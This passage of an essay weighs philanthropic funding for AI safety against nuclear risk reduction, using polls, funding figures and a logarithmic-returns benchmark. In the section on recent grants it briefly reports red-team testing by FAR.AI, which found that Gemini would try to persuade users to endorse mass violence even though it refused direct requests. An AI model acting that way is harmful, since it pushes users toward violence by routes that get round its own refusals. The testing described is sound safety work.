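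Chapman's survey appears to give the novelty explanation more support. In 2026, AI entered the survey's ten most common fears for the first time. Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third at 51.9%, just behind fear of another world war at 58%. Fear of Iran using nuclear weapons ranked lower, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). A year earlier, 53.7% feared Russia using nuclear weapons, according to Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025).

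However, damage to politics is a much smaller harm than the end of humanity, and a question about one country's weapons does not measure fear of nuclear war in general. AI may also have entered the top ten partly because of which questions the survey asked. Chapman University's alphabetical list for 2025 has only one entry under artificial intelligence, about AI replacing people at work, which 49.2% feared. In 2026 that fear fell below 47.3%, too low for the top ten, and the two AI fears that made the top ten were about politics and the economy. Most other fears that appear in both years' results also fell.

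Concern about AI may have grown since the last direct comparison of the two risks. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. This is higher than YouGov's 2023 figure for nuclear weapons, but the two polls were three years apart and worded their questions differently. A new survey covering both risks could find the levels of concern closer together.

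People who expect a disaster may still not want to do much about it, so the fear they report in surveys is a poor guide to what they would pay to prevent it. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

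The public was more worried about nuclear war than about AI for most or all of the period in which AI took the lead in funding, so AI safety donors were not simply following public opinion. The novelty of AI could still have influenced donors, but then it must have affected them differently from most other people.

### Giving before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and AI became a common subject of conversation within months. If novelty drives AI safety funding, donors should have started giving much more around then.

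The largest donors started long before public concern about AI jumped in 2023. Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2015, when few people outside the field took the risk seriously. YouGov found that the share of Britons who chose AI as one of the three most likely causes of extinction rose only from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022, then jumped to 17% in 2023. AI safety giving more than tripled between 2017 and 2021, while public opinion hardly moved.

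The years after ChatGPT don't fit the novelty explanation either. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. A novelty effect should produce this pattern, with a jump when people first notice something and little change afterwards. But AI safety giving grew about 23-fold between 2023 and 2026, while public concern was flat. Coefficient Giving's biggest increase came a decade after it entered the field.

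FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, so the loss of one large donor may have hidden an increase in giving from others. Attention could also have a delayed effect. ChatGPT may have led talented people to take up AI safety, and donors could make larger grants once those people had started organisations. But donors would then be responding to better projects that the publicity had helped create, which is not a bias.

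Donors who arrived after 2022 fit the novelty explanation better, since AI was already famous when they chose it. The main candidates among AI safety funders are the OpenAI Foundation, Astralis and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which together expect to give roughly $390 million in 2026. Without them, AI safety would still receive about 32 times as much money as nuclear work. The OpenAI Foundation also has a more obvious reason than novelty to fund AI work, because its wealth comes from an AI company.

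Humanity AI, the coalition that MacArthur joined, is a stronger example. Its members came to AI late and chose subjects, such as democracy and work, that closely match the worries Americans reported in Chapman's survey. Publicity about AI probably helped attract this money, but very little of the money counts as AI safety funding, so it does not explain the gap.

Nuclear danger became news again when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but nuclear philanthropy stayed near its usual level. YouGov found that the share of Britons who chose nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of extinction rose from 43% before the invasion to 61% after it, while opinion about other causes barely changed. In March 2022, 71% of American adults thought the invasion had made the use of nuclear weapons more likely. Some funders, including Longview, did respond, but publicity alone did not bring the field many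 new donors.

### Old dangers that gained money and new ones that did not

Coefficient Giving increased its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million by September 2026. Donors who preferred new dangers would probably neglect pandemics too, because pandemics are far older than nuclear weapons and Covid-19 made them familiar to everyone.

The same funder expanded its biosecurity programme almost as fast as its AI safety programme, even though biosecurity deals with a much older danger. Both programmes slightly more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. By September 2026 biosecurity had reached five times its 2024 level, and AI safety was on course to reach about six times its own by the end of the year.

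Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity above AI in 2014, well before today's models existed, so it did not need a connection with AI to take biological risk seriously. Novelty could still account for some of the increase, because AI might have made biological risk new by helping more people design dangerous diseases, and Coefficient Giving discusses its work on the two risks together. But Moskovitz and Tuna also fund work on malaria and other old diseases through GiveWell's recommendations.

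Some newer dangers, such as geoengineering, have attracted far less money. Open Philanthropy ranked geoengineering above AI in 2014 and again in early 2015. The idea that a country could cause a global disaster by cooling the planet was at least as unfamiliar to most people as the idea that AI could cause one. But geoengineering never became a comparable programme, and by 2026 Coefficient Giving's work on catastrophic risks centred on AI and biosecurity.

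Another example from the nuclear field is the danger that military use of AI could make a nuclear crisis harder to control. Governments and researchers have only recently begun to examine this danger closely. Although the technology is very new and the potential harm very large, only about 6% of the money that Carnegie and its partners recently awarded went specifically to this problem. Total funding for it is probably higher, because AI safety funders may pay for some similar work under other headings. Even so, it is hard to find any sign that being new has brought this problem much money.

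These cases show that an old danger can attract much more money and that a new one can attract little. But they are not a random sample, and each danger differs from AI in more than age. Geoengineering, for instance, has no equivalent to the rapid commercial progress that made AI seem urgent.

### Why nuclear work may look stale to donors

The better argument for novelty is that donors may have stopped noticing nuclear risk because it is old, rather than that new dangers especially attract them.

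There is some evidence that people get used to nuclear danger. The share of Americans who thought the war in Ukraine had increased the chance of nuclear weapons being used fell from 71% in March 2022 to 49% in February 2026, according to AP-NORC (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. The share who thought it had increased the chance "a lot" fell from 25% to 10%. Concern about the war's nuclear risks was lower in the second survey even though New START, which set the last limits on the two largest arsenals, had expired two weeks earlier.

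This could also be a sensible change of mind. After four years of fighting without nuclear use, people could reasonably think the war was less likely to turn nuclear than it had seemed at the start. They still worried about nuclear weapons in general. In November 2025, 46% of Americans thought the United States was likely to be in a nuclear war within ten years, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (2025). The following July, YouGov (2026) found that 85% were at least somewhat concerned about North Korea having nuclear weapons.

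Familiarity may affect foundations more than it affects the public. Nuclear policy has treaties, inspectors, conferences and experienced research groups, so a new donor could easily assume that others are already dealing with the problem. MacArthur's evaluators found that the same people had led the field for decades. A donor who wants to make a visible difference may prefer a young field, where one grant can start an organisation.

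Foundations may also tire of problems that never end. Many run fixed-term programmes and want to show a result before they leave. Nuclear risk suits this badly, because it lasts as long as the weapons do, and a year in which their work prevented a war looks like any other year without one. AI safety can seem more like a problem with an end, because donors who expect transformative AI within a few years may see a short period in which their money could be decisive. Powerful AI would still need to be kept safe after that period.

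The history of nuclear philanthropy gives this idea some support. Krepon suspected that MacArthur's new leaders had simply grown tired of the subject, and Hewlett left soon after its grantees helped win a treaty. Foundations seem to leave in good times as well as bad, and fatigue explains this more easily than changes in the danger or in the chance of reducing it.

But some funders have not tired of nuclear work. Carnegie has supported it since the 1980s and recently increased its grants, and Ploughshares has done little else for 45 years. AI safety's main donors also don't seem to lose interest in a cause after a decade. Fatigue mainly explains why funders leave, and departures account for very little of the funding gap. The appeal of novelty could explain much more of the gap only if it also kept new donors from entering nuclear work.

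A preference for new fields is hard to tell apart from a sensible search for neglected ones, because in 2015 both would have led a donor to AI. Either motive could explain why Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to help build a field. By 2026 both should lead donors away from AI, which is no longer new or short of money. Yet Coefficient Giving says that most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for catastrophic risks came this year. Some of the largest went to groups it already supported. Its latest three-year grant to Epoch AI, for instance, is more than double what it gave the group over the previous four years.

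The funder still looks for new ideas in AI safety, and has started a programme called Project Tailwind to find people who could found ambitious organisations. A field that has grown large can still offer good opportunities, but those in AI safety are no longer especially cheap. A donor who mainly wanted untried ideas at a low price could find some in nuclear work, such as ways to stop a nuclear war from escalating.

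Novelty probably matters most when donors choose which fields to examine. A donor who assumes that nuclear policy is old and settled will not read the proposals, and so will not discover that some of them are new. Such a bias could persist even among donors who compare projects fairly once they see them. It would help explain why nuclear giving stayed flat, but not why AI safety giving rose so much.

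Evidence about this kind of bias is scarce because donors rarely explain why they did not enter a field. When foundations publish reasons, staff usually provide them after the decision, and boards keep most of their discussions private. MacArthur has not published the board discussion that led it to leave nuclear work, and Coefficient Giving, in its account of its expansion, does not say whether its staff considered nuclear grants as an alternative. There is even less evidence about anonymous donors.

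Interviews with donors who considered nuclear work and declined would help, especially if researchers could compare their answers with notes made at the time of the decision. An experiment could provide stronger evidence. Researchers could show grantmakers the same proposal, telling half that it came from a new field and half that it came from an established one. The size of the risk and the existing funding would be the same for both groups. If the first group offered more money, newness itself would be the likely reason.

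## Whether the gap is a bias

The reasons AI safety attracts more money than nuclear work do not show whether it should. The gap is a bias only if the donors' aims and the available evidence do not justify it. Much of the money exists because a co-founder of Facebook came to care about AI, but that accident does not make the funding misplaced. Donors who reason carefully can still misdirect money if one of their assumptions is wrong, such as Open Philanthropy's view in 2015 that American and Russian arsenals might keep shrinking anyway.

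### A benchmark for the split

The simple formula for comparing causes assumes that each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same amount of it. The total benefit then rises with the logarithm of spending:

benefit = w × log(spending)

w = probability × badness × tractability

Here tractability means the share of the risk that a doubling of spending would remove. An extra dollar adds w ÷ spending. If that number is higher in one field, donors can do more good by moving money there, and they should stop when the two fields are equal. At that point:

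AI spending ÷ nuclear spending = w for AI ÷ w for nuclear

Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford, proposed this "law of logarithmic returns" for fields with many different problems. People solve the cheap problems first, so progress gets more expensive. For example, the United States has approved new drugs at a roughly constant rate, although research spending has grown exponentially. Cotton-Barratt considers the law a good first approximation, like Moore's law for computer chips. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy also treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, so the benchmark matches the assumption of the largest funder of work on AI risk.

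If the two risks are equally tractable and their outcomes equally bad, spending on each should be proportional to its probability. The table applies this rule to the main published estimates, and the last column shows how it would split the $1.9 billion that philanthropists expect to give to the two fields in 2026.

| Estimates used | AI dollars per nuclear dollar | Nuclear philanthropy in 2026 ($ million) |
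|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 100 | 19 |
| Tournament experts, extinction | 5.5 | 290 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 5.1 | 310 |
| Tournament experts, catastrophe | 1.5 | 760 |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.53 | 1,240 |

The actual ratio of AI safety funding to nuclear funding was 12.6 in 2025 and looks like 41 for 2026. On Ord's figures, nuclear work gets more than its share even at the 2026 ratio. On the experts' extinction figures, the 2025 ratio was more than twice as high as it should have been, and an extra dollar in 2026 would do about 7.5 times as much good in nuclear work as in AI safety.

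A donor who accepts the experts' figures could still defend the 2026 split by arguing that AI risk is at least 7.5 times as tractable as nuclear risk. That difference is large but not absurd. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* assumes that doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times as tractable, and such problems are rare. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to solve 10%. Most problems that people seriously consider should therefore fall between these two.

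A reader of that post replied that the logarithmic rule is a starting assumption for people who know little about a problem. When Covid-19 appeared, doubling spending from $100 billion to $200 billion would have improved the chance of vaccinating the world, while doubling it from $1 million to $2 million would have made no real difference. Donors know something about AI and nuclear risk, so they should adjust the benchmark where they have evidence. But a donor who claims a 7.5-fold difference in tractability should explain its basis, and no funder has published such an estimate.

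### Adding government money

The benchmark concerns everything spent on a risk, and governments spend much more on nuclear risk than philanthropists do. The calculation for 2026 goes like this:

1. **Nuclear, government.** The United States spends about $2.3 billion a year on civilian work to reduce nuclear risk.
2. **AI, government.** Britain's science department, DSIT, plans to spend £60 million a year on the AI Security Institute, or about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound. The American equivalent started with $10 million, according to OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* (2024). Together that is about $90 million.
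3. **Philanthropy.** Donors expect to give $1.9 billion to the two fields, which brings the total to $4.29 billion.
4. **Experts' extinction ratio.** At 5.5 to 1, nuclear work should get one dollar in every 6.5, or $660 million. The US government already spends more than three times that, so philanthropists should give nothing.
5. **Superforecasters' catastrophe ratio.** At 0.53 to 1, nuclear work should get one dollar in every 1.53, or $2.8 billion. Philanthropists should supply the $500 million that the government does not.

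The $90 million is too low, because it covers only two countries and the American figure is from 2024. If governments spent $300 million on AI safety, the last answer would rise from $500 million to about $640 million, and nuclear philanthropy would still get nothing under the experts' ratio. The nuclear figure is also incomplete because it covers only the United States.

With government money counted in full, AI safety will receive about 83 cents in 2026 for every dollar that goes to reducing nuclear risk. Based on the experts' extinction figures, the next dollar would then do between six and seven times as much good in AI safety as in nuclear work, whereas without the full count nuclear work has a large advantage.

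Counting AI companies' spending on safety would strengthen the case for nuclear funding, but nobody has published a total. One of the few figures comes from Manifund, which reports that the chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Company budgets would have to be large enough to bring AI safety spending from all sources to about $12.7 billion a year before the experts' ratio justified any nuclear philanthropy.

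### Whether government money replaces private grants

The calculation above assumes that government and foundation dollars are interchangeable. When a government secures a store of uranium, it leaves one fewer opportunity to reduce the risk, but it doesn't weaken the case for funding unofficial talks with Chinese experts. How much government spending weakens the case for philanthropy depends mainly on how much of the government's work philanthropists would otherwise have wanted to fund.

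Call that share s, and assume for simplicity that it is the same in both fields. The 2026 split matches the experts' extinction ratio when:

(1,852 + 90s) ÷ (45 + 2,300s) = 5.5

On these figures, nuclear work already gets at least its share of funding if more than about 13 cents of each government dollar replaces private grants. Below that, it gets too little. The replacement rate matters less for donors with other estimates. On Ord's figures, nuclear work gets enough even if government money replaces no private grants, and on the superforecasters' catastrophe figures, it gets too little even if every government dollar replaces a private one.

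There is good reason to think the share is low, since governments seldom fund criticism of their own nuclear policy. In a review for Founders Pledge, James Scouras, a former chief scientist of an advanced research office at a US defence agency, argues that philanthropists can fund such criticism instead, and that nuclear risk is "far too important to leave to the generals". He thinks the United States has relied too heavily on deterrence and needs to prepare for its failure.

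MacArthur's departure also suggests that the share is low. Its $15 million a year was less than 1% of nuclear funding, counting the government's budget. If philanthropic and government money were interchangeable, MacArthur's main grantees would have had little reason to worry about losing its grants, but most of them were worried.

Government money can even make private grants more valuable, as the Nunn-Lugar programme showed. If a $1 million grant led the US government to use 1% of its $2.3 billion better, it would improve the use of $23 million. But AI donors can also influence governments and companies that have far more money than they do, so a large public budget is a weaker argument for nuclear work than it first appears.

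Still, 13% is a low threshold. Some government spending overlaps with what foundations support, such as research on verifying treaties, and a breakdown of the $2.3 billion by type of work would help show how much. Until someone produces one, a donor who relies on the experts' extinction figures cannot be confident that nuclear work gets too little funding or too much.

### How much worse extinction is than mass death

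Donors who care only about extinction should use the extinction ratios, and donors who consider a catastrophe just as bad should use the catastrophe ratios. Most people's views are somewhere in between. If extinction is k times as bad as a catastrophe that people survive, the weighted risk is:

chance of a catastrophe short of extinction + k × chance of extinction

For the superforecasters, this comes to 1.75% + 0.38% × k for AI and 3.93% + 0.074% × k for nuclear weapons. The table gives the ratio for different values of k.

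| How many times as bad extinction is | Experts' ratio of AI to nuclear | Superforecasters' ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

The superforecasters' ratio passes 1, putting AI ahead of nuclear weapons, when extinction is counted as about seven times as bad as a catastrophe. For a donor who simply counts deaths, the ranking depends on how many people a typical catastrophe would kill. Extinction would kill about ten times as many people as the smallest event that counted as a catastrophe, so this donor might put AI slightly ahead. But many catastrophes would kill more than the minimum. If the typical one killed two billion people, extinction would be only four times as bad and nuclear weapons would come first.

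The ratio never rises above about 5.5, however much a donor cares about humanity's long-term future, so that concern alone cannot justify a ratio of 41. A donor who ignores government money also needs a much higher estimate of AI risk than the tournament's, or a reason to think AI is more tractable. Adjusting the superforecasters' figures for faster AI progress raises their extinction ratio only to about nine.

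Part of the remaining difference could come from permanent disasters that leave people alive, which Ord's estimate includes and the tournament's does not. Nuclear war might also cause this kind of lasting damage. Founders Pledge asks whether civilisation would recover after a large war, whether it would recover with good values, and whether a totalitarian power might take over. It concludes that the answers are mostly speculation. A donor who adds these outcomes to the AI estimate should also add them to the nuclear one.

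### Where the two risks overlap

The benchmark treats AI and nuclear war as separate problems, but each can make the other worse. Longview Philanthropy warns that militaries are adopting AI faster than anyone is agreeing on rules for it. Founders Pledge asks whether a nuclear war would lead countries to develop dangerous technologies faster and less safely.

Even a small overlap changes the ratio a lot, because the nuclear extinction estimate is so low. Suppose a tenth of the experts' 3% risk of extinction from AI involves nuclear weapons, and nuclear work is the best way to reduce that part. Moving those 0.3 percentage points from AI to nuclear lowers the ratio from 5.5 to 3.2. The tenth is invented for illustration. Technical AI safety work might also reduce that part, for example by making military systems more reliable.

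A nuclear war could also interrupt AI safety work before it has an effect, but this matters less. Founders Pledge estimates a roughly 1% chance of nuclear war each year, which implies about a 4% chance over the next four years. Even if a nuclear war ended AI safety work completely, that risk would reduce the work's expected value by at most 4%.

### How quickly returns fall as AI money grows

Logarithmic returns are only one possibility. If returns fall more slowly as a field grows, donors should put a larger share of their money into whichever field looks better. In general, if the benefit grows with spending raised to the power p, then:

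AI spending ÷ nuclear spending = (w for AI ÷ w for nuclear)^(1 ÷ (1 − p))

Logarithmic returns correspond to a p of zero. Karnofsky (2016) guessed in *Worldview Diversification* that giving ten times as much to a cause like AI risk would accomplish about twice as much, which makes p about 0.3. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in new ones, where p is 0.5. Wagner-Döbler measured progress by counting the leading contributors to each field, and Cotton-Barratt notes that this may be a poor measure.

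| How returns behave | Ratio on Ord's figures | Ratio on experts' extinction figures | Ratio on superforecasters' catastrophe figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 | 5.5 | 0.53 |
| Ten times the money, twice the good | about 730 | 11 | 0.41 |
| Square root | 10,000 | 30 | 0.28 |

Applying Karnofsky's guess to the experts' figures gives a ratio close to that of donors' funding in 2025. Square-root returns give a ratio of 30, most of the way to 41. So a donor could defend a gap near today's without relying on Ord, by arguing that AI safety is still young enough for large grants to achieve a lot.

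Funding has grown so fast that this argument is getting harder to make. In 2016 Karnofsky thought tens of millions of dollars a year could pay for the best opportunities in AI risk, and that spending much more would bring strongly diminishing returns. Coefficient Giving now expects to commit over $1 billion a year. If Karnofsky's rule held from $50 million up to that level and nothing else had changed, the last dollar would achieve about an eighth as much as a dollar did at $50 million. But much else has changed. There are more researchers to fund, and the systems they study now exist.

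Fast growth creates a separate problem, because finding good projects takes time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving's AI staff in May 2026, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually stay in an account for another year.

If staff time is the main limit, funding nuclear work would take less away from AI work than the benchmark implies. Unspent money is not reducing AI risk, so spending some of it elsewhere would sacrifice little in the short run. The nuclear consortium has already reviewed its applications and has far more promising ones than it can fund, so an AI funder could support some of them without using much of its own staff's time. The main objection is that money saved now could fund AI work later, when there are more people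 to assess it. That is a good reason to keep some in reserve, though Anthropic's founders and staff may soon give several times the current total.

### What the next grants would buy

The benchmark uses averages for whole fields, but a donor chooses between particular grants. Two recent grants of almost the same size show how hard the comparison is.

Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to a team at the AI safety group FAR.AI. The group had found that Google's Gemini model would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when asked directly for the same material. Google then built its own tests and cut the rate at which Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The grant pays for similar tests that European regulators could use. Meanwhile, Carnegie Corporation of New York and its partners gave $491,000 to the University of Wisconsin–Madison to model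 the effects of nuclear war.

FAR.AI's work quickly produced a clear result, and the nuclear project probably will not. But a chatbot that refuses to argue for violence may do little to prevent extinction, while better models of nuclear winter could change how much donors and governments worry about nuclear war. Neither funder has published an estimate of how much its grant would reduce risk.

Acceptance rates are a poor guide to which field is short of money, because open calls with different purposes can have similar rates. A Manifund project named grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants for AI safety grants. That low rate may reflect many good ideas and too little money, but rates were similar in a small European AI Fund programme for civil society groups (*What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call*), in ACX Grants, which funds work on any subject (*ACX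 Grants Results 2025*, 2025), and in the UK AI Security Institute's larger call for alignment research. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted a far larger share of its applicants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023).

| Programme | Subject | Projects funded | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers | Nuclear risk | 12 of nearly 500 | about 2.4% |
| European AI Fund | AI and civil society | 7 of 159 | 4.4% |
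| grantmaking.ai | AI safety | 33 of 581 | 5.7% |
| ACX Grants | Any subject | 42 of 654 | 6.4% |
| Alignment Project | AI alignment | 60 of over 800 | under 7.5% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022 to April 2023 | Long-term risks | 327 | 37.4% |

These rates depend heavily on how each funder runs its programme, and most funders set the budget before they know how many people will apply. One person can also apply to several programmes and count as a rejection in each. ACX Grants turned down some good ideas because its reviewers could not assess them in enough depth or had conflicts of interest, so more money alone would not have got those ideas funded.

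The quality of the rejected proposals is more useful for judging where money is scarce. Reviewers for grantmaking.ai endorsed 91 applications and screened out 143. If all 33 winners were among those endorsed, funding the other 58 at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost $1.8 million, or 0.1% of expected AI safety funding for 2026. Funding the promising nuclear proposals that the consortium turned down would have cost about $63 million, more than philanthropists give to nuclear work in a year. This suggests that money is scarcer in nuclear work, although the AI round covered only small grants and each group of reviewers set its own standard.

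Some larger AI groups also say they need more. In a reply to the recruitment post, one commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that a good group can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may be seeking money from other funders to avoid depending on one, or waiting for busy staff to review it. It may also have useful plans that would do too little good per dollar to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. The last reason matters most because it would be fair to judge the nuclear proposals by the same standard.

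### Spreading money and concentrating it

All these estimates are uncertain, so a donor has to decide how much to rely on the best guess. Karnofsky defended what Open Philanthropy called "worldview diversification", which means putting significant money behind each of several plausible sets of moral values, factual beliefs and ways of handling uncertainty.

Part of the case for spreading money across worldviews is arithmetic. Suppose a donor is choosing among ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good if given to the best one and 1 unit if given to any other. Spreading the money evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units. If ten times the money does only twice the good, giving everything to the best one achieves 5 × 2 = 10 units.

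Karnofsky also imagined people with different values deciding what to do before any of them knew who would end up rich. They might all agree that whoever did should give something to the others' causes. That person would achieve up to half less for their own cause, but everyone else would gain much more. Supporting several causes also gives a funder trained staff in each, in case it changes its mind.

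The case for concentration is strongest when one option looks far better than the rest. If a worldview seems 10,000 times as good as the others, even a small chance that it is right can make it the best choice. A foundation won't go bankrupt if its grants achieve nothing, so it has less reason than an investor to avoid risk. Karnofsky accepted that diversification makes sense only if the options have roughly similar expected value.

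When Karnofsky set out the diversification policy, he treated concern for global catastrophic risks as one worldview, alongside others that favour poor people or farm animals. Coefficient Giving can therefore follow the policy by funding malaria charities, animal welfare and AI safety, without giving anything to nuclear groups.

But the disagreement about AI is also the kind of uncertainty that Karnofsky had in mind, since informed people reach very different conclusions from the same arguments. If a donor divided $1.9 billion by putting 80% behind Ord's ratio and 20% behind the superforecasters' catastrophe ratio, nuclear work would get 1% of the first part and 65% of the second. That is about 14% of the total, or roughly $260 million, nearly six times what nuclear work gets now. Karnofsky did not say how a funder should divide its money, and counting government spending would lower the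 figure. Still, even a donor who mostly agrees with Ord would need to be very sure of that view to leave nuclear work at $45 million on these grounds.

### One donor's bias and a distortion in the whole field

A field can get the wrong amount of money even if none of its donors is biased. Ignoring government money, Ord's figures imply that nuclear philanthropy should total $19 million this year. A donor who accepts those figures and follows the benchmark is right to give nuclear work nothing, because other people already give more than twice that amount.

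A donor who accepts the experts' extinction figures and doubts that government money is much of a substitute should instead give only to nuclear work until its funding reaches $290 million a year, which would take another $245 million a year. No nuclear funder gives close to that much. The shortfall therefore exists because nuclear work lacks a donor that large, and existing donors need not have made a mistake.

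The views of people with very large fortunes therefore count for much more than anyone else's. The AI boom enriched people who took advanced AI seriously, so the money went disproportionately to one side of the argument. This makes donors' errors less likely to cancel out than if wealth were unrelated to opinions about AI. Those people were right about how fast AI would improve and how valuable it would be, and that should count in their favour. But it is only weak evidence about whether AI will cause extinction, and no evidence about the risk of nuclear war.

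Shared advice can make the distortion worse. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. Its AI staff say they are advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. The advice may be very good, and it saves new donors from repeating the same research. But if Coefficient Giving is wrong to pass over nuclear work, many other donors could repeat the mistake while appearing to have reached the same conclusion independently.

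Coefficient Giving's staff could test whether the organization itself is biased by judging a sample of the consortium's unfunded proposals by the standard they use for AI grants, after stating how much government money they think should count. If most of the proposals fell short, its decision to stay out of nuclear work would look reasonable by its own standard. If many met the standard and Coefficient Giving still declined to fund them, that would be good evidence of bias. The consortium has already published data on its applicants and how it chose between them, so much of the preparation is done.
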